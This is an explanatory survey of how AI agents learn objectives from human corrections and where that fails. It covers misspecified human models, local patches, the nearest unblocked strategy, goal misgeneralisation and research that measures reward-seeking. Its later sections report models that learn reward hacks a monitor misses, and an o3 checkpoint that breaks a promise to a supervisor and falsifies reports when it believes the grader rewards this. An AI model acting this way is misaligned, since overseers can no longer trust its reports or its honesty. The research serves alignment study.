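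These overseers differ a great deal from the learner's model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines what happens when the model is almost right. It first shows that the learner can still get the objective badly wrong when actions can vary continuously. In that setting, for any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half its largest possible value.

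Hong and colleagues' construction relies on a very narrow habit. Suppose overseers choose a clearance between 0 and 1 metre. Overseers with one extreme objective behave as the learner's model predicts, except that they choose clearances within a particular window, a trillionth of a metre wide, a billion times more often. This affects only about one choice in a thousand, so the model is nearly right. But if the single clearance the learner observes falls in that window, it almost certainly came from an overseer with the extreme objective. The learner's model leaves out the habit, so the learner infers a different objective. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the habit has to match the observed data exactly.

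Their second result rules out such habits by requiring the probability of each action to change smoothly as the weights change. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real policy and the modelled one. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the weights change. Halving the error in the model, as measured by D, halves the bound.

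The bound is of limited help for corrections because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the weights. When every push changes laptop distance and edge distance in the same ratio, some changes to the weights leave every probability the same. No positive c then exists, so the theorem gives no bound.

Even when the bound applies, it can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence D for short-sighted people. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, this limit is 40. For comparison, a model that assigns 50% probability to an action the person always takes has a divergence of 0.69.

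The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people flew a simulated lunar lander, and the learner had to infer where they wanted to land. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model of them started as near-perfect flying and was gradually mixed with a policy trained to imitate them. As the model improved, the error in the inferred landing spot shrank, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. But the learner had to infer only one number, and every change moved the model toward the right answer. Someone improving a model without knowing the right answer might fix one error and introduce another.

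### When the agent lacks the right feature

Even a perfect model of how people choose will fail if the overseer cares about something the agent cannot represent. Suppose a robot represents a cup's height above the table but not its tilt. The overseer twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly. If the robot tracks its uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible weight on height, this correction will raise the probability of weights that favour carrying the cup low. The probabilities still sum to one, so the robot can become confident in one of these weights even though all of them are wrong.

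Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot also estimate how well its known features explain a push. It looks for the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed those features by the same amount as the actual push, u. Its confidence is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort, so the confidence is high. Someone who twists the cup uses far more force than the slight drop required, so the confidence is low. For a seven-jointed arm with λ = 1, wasting 0.5 units of squared effort gives a confidence of 7, while wasting 7 units gives 0.5.

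The robot then scales its usual update by a number w between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ + α w ΔΦ.

w depends largely on the probability that a known feature explains the push. To relate this probability to β̂, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and collected single corrections from them. With w = 0.1, the inward push in the cup example would move the weights from (0, 0, 1) to (0.03, 0.025, 0.98) instead of (0.3, 0.25, 0.8).

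Twelve other people took part in the main study, correcting a robot arm in four tasks. In two tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each kind. Participants first saw the faulty motion and the desired one. They used both the new method and the standard one without knowing how either worked.

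| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the robot's motion and the desired one | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with the new method (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with the new method (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. We should expect this from a method that ignores corrections it can't explain, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning something wrong from it but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted. With 12 participants, the study also can't establish that the method has no downside when the robot does know the feature.

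The robot's confidence can be low even when no feature is missing. In a separate test, people demonstrated how to carry a cup close to the table, a task that depended on a feature the robot knew. The optimal motion lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so the known feature seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

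### Teaching a new feature

When a robot cannot explain a correction, it can ask the person what it is missing instead of ignoring the correction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces feature traces for this purpose. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should be strongest at the start of the trace and weaken steadily.

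Every earlier position in a trace should score higher than every later one, so each trace provides many comparisons. A trace with 39 positions, the average in one experiment, gives 741 ordered pairs. The robot also treats all the traces' starting points as equal, and all their end points as equal, so ten such traces give 7,500 comparisons in total. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot then adds the feature to its objective with a weight of zero and returns to the original push, which it can now explain.

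Twelve people tried the method in a simulator, each giving ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer to the true ones than random features were, and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.0964). The researchers then combined the participants' features with expert corrections to learn full objectives, which were more accurate than those a neural network had learned from expert demonstrations on a real robot.

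However, participants were told which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can isolate whatever prompted their own correction. All the participants had technical backgrounds. Bobu and colleagues also expect that abstract features such as comfort would be harder to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. A person teaches the robot each feature separately, then teaches it how to combine them.

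Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. If every trace moves from the laptop toward the middle of the table, the new feature could represent closeness to the laptop or closeness to the edge. The researchers' own traces therefore started at different heights and led away from the laptop in several directions. Even so, the networks learned false correlations when given both positions and orientations, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two.

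### A wrong explanation that fits

A robot asks for traces only if its confidence is low, but its confidence can stay high when a feature it already knows fits corrections that people made for another reason. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues found this problem when they asked 12 people to demonstrate carrying a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot knew about distance from a laptop but not about distance from a person. When people started from one position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every objective it considered. When they started from another, some people's paths also stayed clear of the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot was confident that the person was avoiding the laptop.

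Combining all 12 demonstrations from that position helped by lowering the robot's confidence, but only because other people had taken a different path, straight past the laptop. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for agents that can represent more objectives, since one of those objectives is more likely to fit whatever the person does.

For corrections, even varied data may not reduce the robot's confidence. Suppose the robot knows about distance from the table's edge but not about the laptop. A straight push toward the middle efficiently increases edge distance, so β̂ is high. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle and the overseer pushes the arm back toward the edge, that push efficiently reduces edge distance, so β̂ is high again. The robot estimates β̂ from each push separately, without checking whether one objective could explain both. It would reverse its weight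 on edge distance, with no sign that it was missing a feature.

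## When the learned fix is only a local patch

A local patch is a fix that produces the intended behaviour near the corrected cases but not in other cases where the same objective should apply. For example, a robot that misinterprets a corrective push can still do what the overseer wants as long as nothing on the table changes.

Suppose a writing assistant has so far written only payment reminders to clients. It keeps adding jokes, its user keeps deleting them, and it soon learns to write the reminders without jokes. At least four rules fit all of the user's edits.

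| Rule | Payment reminder to a client (corrected) | Expenses query to a colleague | Thank-you note to a client | Lunch invitation to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jokes at all | No joke | No joke | No joke | No joke |
| No jokes to clients | No joke | Joke | No joke | Joke |
| No jokes about money | No joke | No joke | Joke | Joke |
| No jokes to clients about money | No joke | Joke | Joke | Joke |

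All four rules belong to the identified set. They give the same result for payment reminders, so the edits provide no reason to prefer one to another, but they give different results for the other three kinds of email. The assistant's behaviour on those emails depends on which rule its learning algorithm happens to select.

Let a_R(x) be the best action in situation x under objective R. A local patch is possible if a_R(x) is the same for every R in the identified set in each corrected situation, but differs between some of them in another situation. It becomes a problem if the learner settles on an objective that gives the wrong action in a situation the agent will face.

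### Three causes

The simplest cause is a lack of support, where the corrections do not cover the situations that matter. If the assistant has never written a condolence letter, edits to its payment reminders reveal little about how such a letter should read. Similarly, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning cannot make a trait more or less common if none of the actions the model tries has that trait.

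A fix can also stay local because a proxy matched the intended feature in every case that was corrected. In the email example, every message to a client was also about money. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known case of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

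Reinforcement learning can spread a proxy that nobody rewards. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and the five accurate ones earn a reward of 1 while the others earn nothing. Four of the accurate answers are long, but only one of the inaccurate ones is. If training keeps only the rewarded answers, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 80%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the same result. In its simplest form,

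change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward,

which here is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. *Trait Hitchhiking* tests this idea on a small simulated policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that the researchers had linked to quality became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function never mentioned it.

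The third cause is the learning method, which may copy the corrected behaviour without inferring a reason for it. Such a learner could receive edits to all four kinds of email, enough to rule out three of the rules in the table, and still have no basis for handling a fifth kind. More data would help only in the situations it covers.

### Copying behaviour or inferring a reason

Economists similarly distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise how people behave, from structural models, which infer the preferences behind the behaviour. Rawat and Rust liken reduced-form models to imitation learning, which copies what people do in each state, and structural models to inverse reinforcement learning.

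A reduced-form model can predict the effect of a change if similar changes happened often enough in the past. Denmark's tax on new cars is one of the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data are little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, instead estimated people's preferences about owning and trading cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

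In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained that people respond to the policies in force, so a new policy can change the patterns of past behaviour that a forecaster relies on. Patterns learned from corrections have the same weakness. An agent that has learned only to predict when its overseer will push its arm cannot foresee how those pushes would change if the arm were lighter.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies training procedures that keep the copies of an agent whose actions earn a reward and drop the rest. Training then depends only on how often each action is rewarded in each situation, not on who judged it or by what criteria. If an automated scorer in a sandbox checks only whether the agent finished its task, finishing always earns the reward, so the record of rewards doesn't show when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

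Fitting a reward function does not by itself solve the problem. The log π estimator, for example, fits every choice but only restates the policy. A structural model can predict behaviour in new conditions only if its assumptions about what people care about are roughly right. When they are, the method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%, but few overseers will ever provide corrections as varied as those trips.

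### The nearest unblocked strategy

An overseer can also correct an agent by forbidding something. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an optimiser with an unchanged goal will respond with the closest thing that is still allowed. Suppose an AI chooses option X because it scores highest under the AI's objective. Its programmers dislike X, so they subtract a penalty from the score of every option in a category that includes X. The AI then picks the best option outside the category, which will often resemble X because similar options tend to score well for the same reasons.

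Arbital describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives heroin a score of 50, cocaine 49 and taking out someone's garbage 3. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −50, so the AI switches to cocaine rather than to the garbage. In Arbital's story, the programmers ban more drugs, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to administer them. When they ban that, it plans to pay people to do it. After they ban persuading people to take drugs, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then the AI becomes more capable and discovers that it could alter people's brains directly.

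Arbital lists three conditions for a fix to be only a local patch. The AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking one option leads it to another that also qualifies. The range of options must be too complicated for anyone to describe all the close substitutes. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Banning the centre square in noughts and crosses is safe, because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent. In chess, the programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need to patch bad moves one by one.

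Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies with the letter of the law. Language models provide a more direct example. Penalising the reward hacks (ways of cheating at a task) that a monitor detects can teach a model hacks that the monitor misses. However, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) prevented both kinds of hack in small models by confining what the model learned from detected hacks to parameters they later removed.

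A commenter on the Arbital page, Paul, objects that nobody is likely to build an AI that maximises an explicit goal with a list of exceptions, because the design looks doomed for many other reasons. This is a fair criticism of the happiness example. But the problem with monitors suggests that ordinary training can have the same effect without an explicit goal, because the task reward stays the same while the penalty covers only some of the ways to cheat.

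### When a correction does generalise

The argument fails if a correction changes the goal rather than just restricting the options. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its designers forbid it to break white vases, it may break a blue one and then a red one. The post suggests that the robot should treat these bans as examples and infer that it should not break any vases.

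One commenter points out that this is likely to work when the intended rule is simpler than the unwanted one, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". But sometimes the unwanted rule is simpler. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than any description of what they want. In a later comment, someone who appears to be the post's author says they no longer really agree with the post, but the point about simplicity does not depend on the rest of it.

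A preference for simple rules can also make a correction generalise too far. The simplest rule in the email example is "no jokes at all". If the user objects only to jokes in messages to clients, an assistant that learns this rule won't offend clients with jokes, but its emails to colleagues will be duller than the user wants.

Salience matters as well as simplicity. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 environments outside their training. They found that salient features drove how the agents' goals generalised. So when an overseer's real concern is inconspicuous, an agent may instead learn a more noticeable feature that happens to accompany it.

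The classic example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent could learn the wrong goal even when the reward was correct. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Playing more levels of the same kind would not have helped, since "run right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward unless the coin is somewhere else.

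### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A language model's equivalent of the right-hand end of the level may be the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. A model that tries to score well with the grader behaves like one that tries to serve its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, distinguishes these two aims by making models believe that the grader rewards something different from what another authority wants.

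Stating an authority's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the statement or may recognise a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward this. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on about 4,600 synthetic documents per authority, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the authority's preferences. None of the documents was meant to show AI models acting on these preferences, since the fine-tuned models could then have imitated what they read.

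Documents about the grader alone would leave another ambiguity. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers feature f and the other authority prefers the alternative. In the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. They then calculated

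gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when the other authority prefers f),

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then measured three harmless features of Python style, such as the choice of quotation marks. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. On three other evaluations, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the version trained to please users had learned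 its target less thoroughly than the other two. This explanation is plausible, but the result makes the method a less certain test of whether a model really serves its users.

They then studied four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models the public used. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

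The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
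| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test given only under the first belief would have made the late checkpoint look like the better model. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, the gap in honesty between the two beliefs was also much larger at the late checkpoint.

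Models trained to cheat for reward showed a similar pattern. Such training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The o3 result also may not hold for other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The study by Højmark and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, but not that it always does.

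### Why more variety may not help

The usual remedy for a proxy is to train on cases where it differs from the intended objective, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in a different place. This is harder when the proxy is the grader, because the grader supplies the reward in every case. A model that seeks reward scores as well as one with the intended objective when the grader is right, and better when the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks is enough to remove reward-seeking.

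More varied tasks may even encourage reward seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

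Suppose a training run divides 1,000 updates equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets at most 100 updates to develop if there are 10 environments, and at most two if there are 500. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely.

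But trying to do what the user asked also works in many environments, as long as the grader rewards it. The argument gives a reason to expect varied training to weed out narrow tricks, but not to expect seeking reward to beat the intended objective. Which of those two wins depends on how often the grader is wrong and which strategy the model is more likely to try.

There are also more than two candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make related motivations plausible. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish between all of these. For example, one model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might want it only to avoid being modified. The two would behave alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it.

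### Changing what the same examples teach

Developers can sometimes change what a model learns from a set of examples without changing the behaviour in them. In inoculation prompting, which several research groups described in 2025, developers explicitly request or allow the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then remove that instruction when they use the model.

Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing its tests by cheating. If the prompt asked for a working program, the reward suggests that passing tests matters more than following instructions. If the prompt allowed any way of passing the tests, the rewarded behavior also fits a model that follows instructions. A model that follows instructions should stop cheating when a later prompt asks for a working program.

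The new prompt does not rule out the bad objective, though, because a model that cheats whenever it can would produce the same example under either prompt. Inoculation prompting therefore puts the intended objective back into the identified set, but the model's existing tendencies must still favour that objective for the model to learn it. This fits Højmark and colleagues' assessment that the method can partly reduce the problem but still lead to undesirable generalisation. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes both a risk and an opportunity in the fact that training constrains a model's motivations less than its actions. The opportunity is that developers may be able to encourage good motivations even in environments that reward bad behaviour.

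Some safety training does carry over to new situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, broadly improved performance on alignment tests. OpenAI did not release the details of its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model showed more of the desired traits in subject areas left out of the training, did better on other alignment benchmarks, and was harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to adopt a bad persona.

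This result is evidence against the idea that behavioural training only ever fixes the cases it covers. The model had to apply what it learned to subjects it had not seen in that training, and an independent team got the same main result as OpenAI. But two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

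The benchmarks also don't show why GPT-OSS-20B improved. A model that values honesty would do well on them, and so would one that had learned that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Applying the contrastive method before and after this kind of training would help show which of the two a model had learned.

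### What a test for a patch must contain

A test can reveal a local patch only if it includes cases where the objectives that still fit the corrections disagree. More payment reminders would not help with the email assistant, because all four rules would pass every time. An expenses query to a colleague and a thank-you note to a client would distinguish the four rules without the lunch invitation, since each rule gives a different pair of answers.

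In general, let R\* be the intended objective. For every surviving objective R that would cause the wrong behaviour in use, the test needs at least one situation x where

a_R(x) ≠ a_R\*(x).

Testing on a random sample held back from the training cases cannot distinguish objectives that agree on all of those cases. The right test cases depend on the suspected problem. To find out whether a ban has only moved the agent to a close substitute, the tester has to give the agent options it did not have before. If the agent may have merely copied a correction, the tester has to change the circumstances so that the copied action no longer serves its purpose.

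Someone also has to know the right answer in each case. If the tester suspects that a model is optimizing for its grader's approval, the same grader cannot mark the test, because the model would pass whether or not the suspicion is correct.

The test also covers only the explanations someone thought to include. Suppose the user dislikes jokes on weekdays but enjoys them at weekends. If the assistant writes both test emails on a Tuesday, the user will delete the jokes from both, and the tester will conclude that the user never wants jokes.

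## Acting well under ambiguity, and evidence that reduces it

An agent often has to act before it knows which objective the overseer intends. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can still limit how often it makes mistakes, even if it never identifies that objective.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

An agent faces a series of tasks, each with a known reward, such as points for a short route. The overseer also has a private objective that stays the same in every task, such as protecting the laptop. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the overseer accepts it if its score is within ε of the best possible. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and the overseer shows the agent the best policy.

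Suppose the cup-carrying arm has three unknown weights, for laptop distance, edge distance and a short path, each between −1 and 1. The agent finds the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the possible weights and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. The centre is initially (0, 0, 0), so the agent follows the task reward alone and takes the shortest route. But the overseer's private weights are (1, 0, 0), and the best route is the inward one from the earlier example, with ΔΦ = (0.3, 0.25, −0.2). If the task gives a short path a weight of 1, the inward route scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 more than the agent's, so the agent's choice counts as a mistake if ε is 0.05.

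The agent now knows that the overseer's route beats its own by more than ε under the true weights. It also knows that the overseer's route does not beat its own under the weights at the centre, because it chose the best route for those. Subtracting one inequality from the other cancels the task reward and leaves

(θ\* − c) · ΔΦ > ε,

where θ\* is the private weights and c is the centre. The agent can therefore discard every θ for which (θ − c) · ΔΦ is negative, which is half of the ellipsoid. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, moves to the new centre and carries on.

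With d unknown weights, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))), a reduction of about 12% when d is 3. The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one gives

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

which grows in proportion to d² log(d/ε). For three weights and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 118 mistakes, and halving the tolerance adds only about 17. Ten weights raise the limit to 1,217.

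The limit on mistakes holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks and the agent never identifies the objective. If the agent carries cups across the same table every day, one demonstration may prevent further mistakes until someone moves the laptop. The limit also counts a ruined laptop and a slightly clumsy route as one mistake each. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the agent has identified every weight to within ε, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point.

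For any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of weights. To prove this, Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that tests one weight at a time. In each task, the agent must decide whether a weight is above or below the midpoint of its remaining range, so it is wrong about half the time. After d tasks, the agent has made about d/2 mistakes and every range has halved. The adversary can repeat this about log(1/ε) times, so some sequences of tasks force a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). This is lower than the ellipsoid method's limit by roughly a factor of d.

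### What the limit assumes

The agent must know all the features that matter and how its actions affect them. The overseer must judge each policy truthfully and then demonstrate the best one. If the overseer demonstrates a poor route by accident, the resulting cut can permanently remove the true weights.

Amin and colleagues say that a flaw the overseer fails to notice should arguably not count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy the overseer, but less reasonable if the flaw causes damage, such as a robot arm dripping coffee on a keyboard. Random audits could provide an estimate of how often such damage goes unnoticed.

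A second version of the method is closer to step-by-step correction. The overseer watches the agent act, stops it at the first action that loses more than ε, and demonstrates a good way to continue from that state. An overseer who began again from the start might never reach the state where the agent went wrong. A single demonstration may be lucky or unlucky, so the agent averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. This multiplies the limit by roughly 1/ε², or 400 when ε is 0.05.

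Later work measures the total value lost instead of counting mistakes, in a setting where the learner sees the best action after every round. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, limited this total loss to order d log T over T rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) allows for people who choose imperfectly, with a total loss that grows with how far their choices fall short of the best. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, removed the dependence on T with a fast algorithm. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduced the total loss to order √d, which is the best possible, but left open whether a fast algorithm could match it. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*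 (2026) addresses that question. These results also limit mistakes, because a learner whose total loss never exceeds C can make at most C/ε mistakes that each lose more than ε.

### When the overseer only improves the result

Most corrections improve on what the agent did without showing the best alternative. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, prove a guarantee for learning from this weaker feedback. They use α for the minimum share of the possible improvement that a correction achieves. If the best ranking of search results is worth 10 more than the one shown and α is 0.1, the user's corrected ranking must be worth at least 1 more.

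The learner updates its weights w with the additive rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived for robot arms, using a step size of one. After T rounds,

average loss ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (average shortfall) / α,

where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. The shortfall is how far a correction falls below the promised share of improvement. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, α is 0.1 and there is no shortfall, the average loss is at most 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 after 40,000.

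The proof shows why the rule works even though it can credit the wrong features. Each correction increases w · w\*, the overlap between the learned and true weights, by exactly the correction's true improvement. But the length of the learned weight vector grows slowly, because no correction is an improvement under the weights the learner already has. After T rounds that length is at most 2R√T, so the total true improvement from all corrections is at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. The average improvement per round must therefore shrink as T grows.

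The shortfall matters when people never correct certain flaws. Suppose a user fixes the spelling in an assistant's emails but never their structure. Once the spelling is perfect, the corrections stop and the loss from bad structure remains, however many emails the assistant writes. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) study experts who can make only small local improvements like these, and measure success by the expert's effort over time. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) doesn't assume that the learner knows all the features. Users can supply new ones by criticising an example.

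To check whether users' real behaviour provides improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the original list, and five assessors judged how relevant the results were. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks remained reliable even when the researchers had secretly reversed the list or swapped its top two results. The study supports treating a correction as a likely improvement, at least for search, where people can judge a result fairly quickly.

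### Letting the agent choose the tasks

An agent that can design its own tasks can learn the objective much faster. In every state of Amin and colleagues' construction, the overseer can either stay there forever or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The agent adds a known task reward R(s) for staying in state s. The overseer stays if θ\*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each choice shows whether θ\*(s) is above or below −R(s).

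This allows a binary search. Suppose the private reward for a state is −0.3, and the agent knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward, the overseer leaves, so the private reward is below zero. With a task reward of 0.5, the overseer stays, so the private reward is above −0.5. With 0.25, the overseer leaves, so it is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, and after seven the midpoint is within 1/128 of the true value. Each demonstration includes a choice in every state, so seven are enough whether there is one state or a hundred. In general, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows as log(1/ε).

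The seventh task in this example sets the threshold at about −0.297, so the overseer must notice a difference of 0.003. People are unlikely to be that precise, and a wrong answer early in the search puts every later question in the wrong part of the range. The method is better evidence of how much well-chosen tasks can reveal than of how many questions a real person would need to answer.

The known task rewards also fix the scale of the objective, which would otherwise remain unknown. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability, because scale never affects which behaviour is best. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, where the observed behaviour fits objectives that really differ. Choosing the right environments can remove the experimental kind entirely. When only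 a fixed list of environments is available, picking the one expected to be most informative at each step does nearly as well as the best plan. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner also selects the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations.

Sometimes the agent can change the task reward but not the environment. Amin and colleagues prove that it can then identify the weights only if the available actions vary the features in every direction. If every route at a table changes laptop distance and edge distance in the ratio 0.3 to 0.25, the agent cannot learn from any task reward how much weight the overseer gives each distance. If the ratio varies slightly, the agent can learn the weights, but with a much larger error.

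### The same objective under different conditions

An agent that can't design tasks may still see the overseer act in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough. They assume that people follow the choice formula from the section on tasks with many steps, and that the reward for each action in each state is the same in both environments, wherever the action leads. In one environment, potential shaping can hide any change in the values of states. With two, a change goes undetected only if it is hidden in both, so the reward is identified up to a constant if constants are the only such changes.

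In the small task, action b leads to state B and action c leads to state C. Let x be the immediate reward for b minus that for c, and let d be the value of B minus that of C. The overseer's choices show the lead of b over c, which is x + 0.9d. Swapping the destinations changes the lead to x − 0.9d. The sum of the two leads is 2x, and their difference is 1.8d. If the lead is 1 in both arrangements, then x = 1 and d = 0, as in the true reward function. The other reward function that fitted the original choices has x = −8 and d = 10, so it would give leads of 1 and −17.

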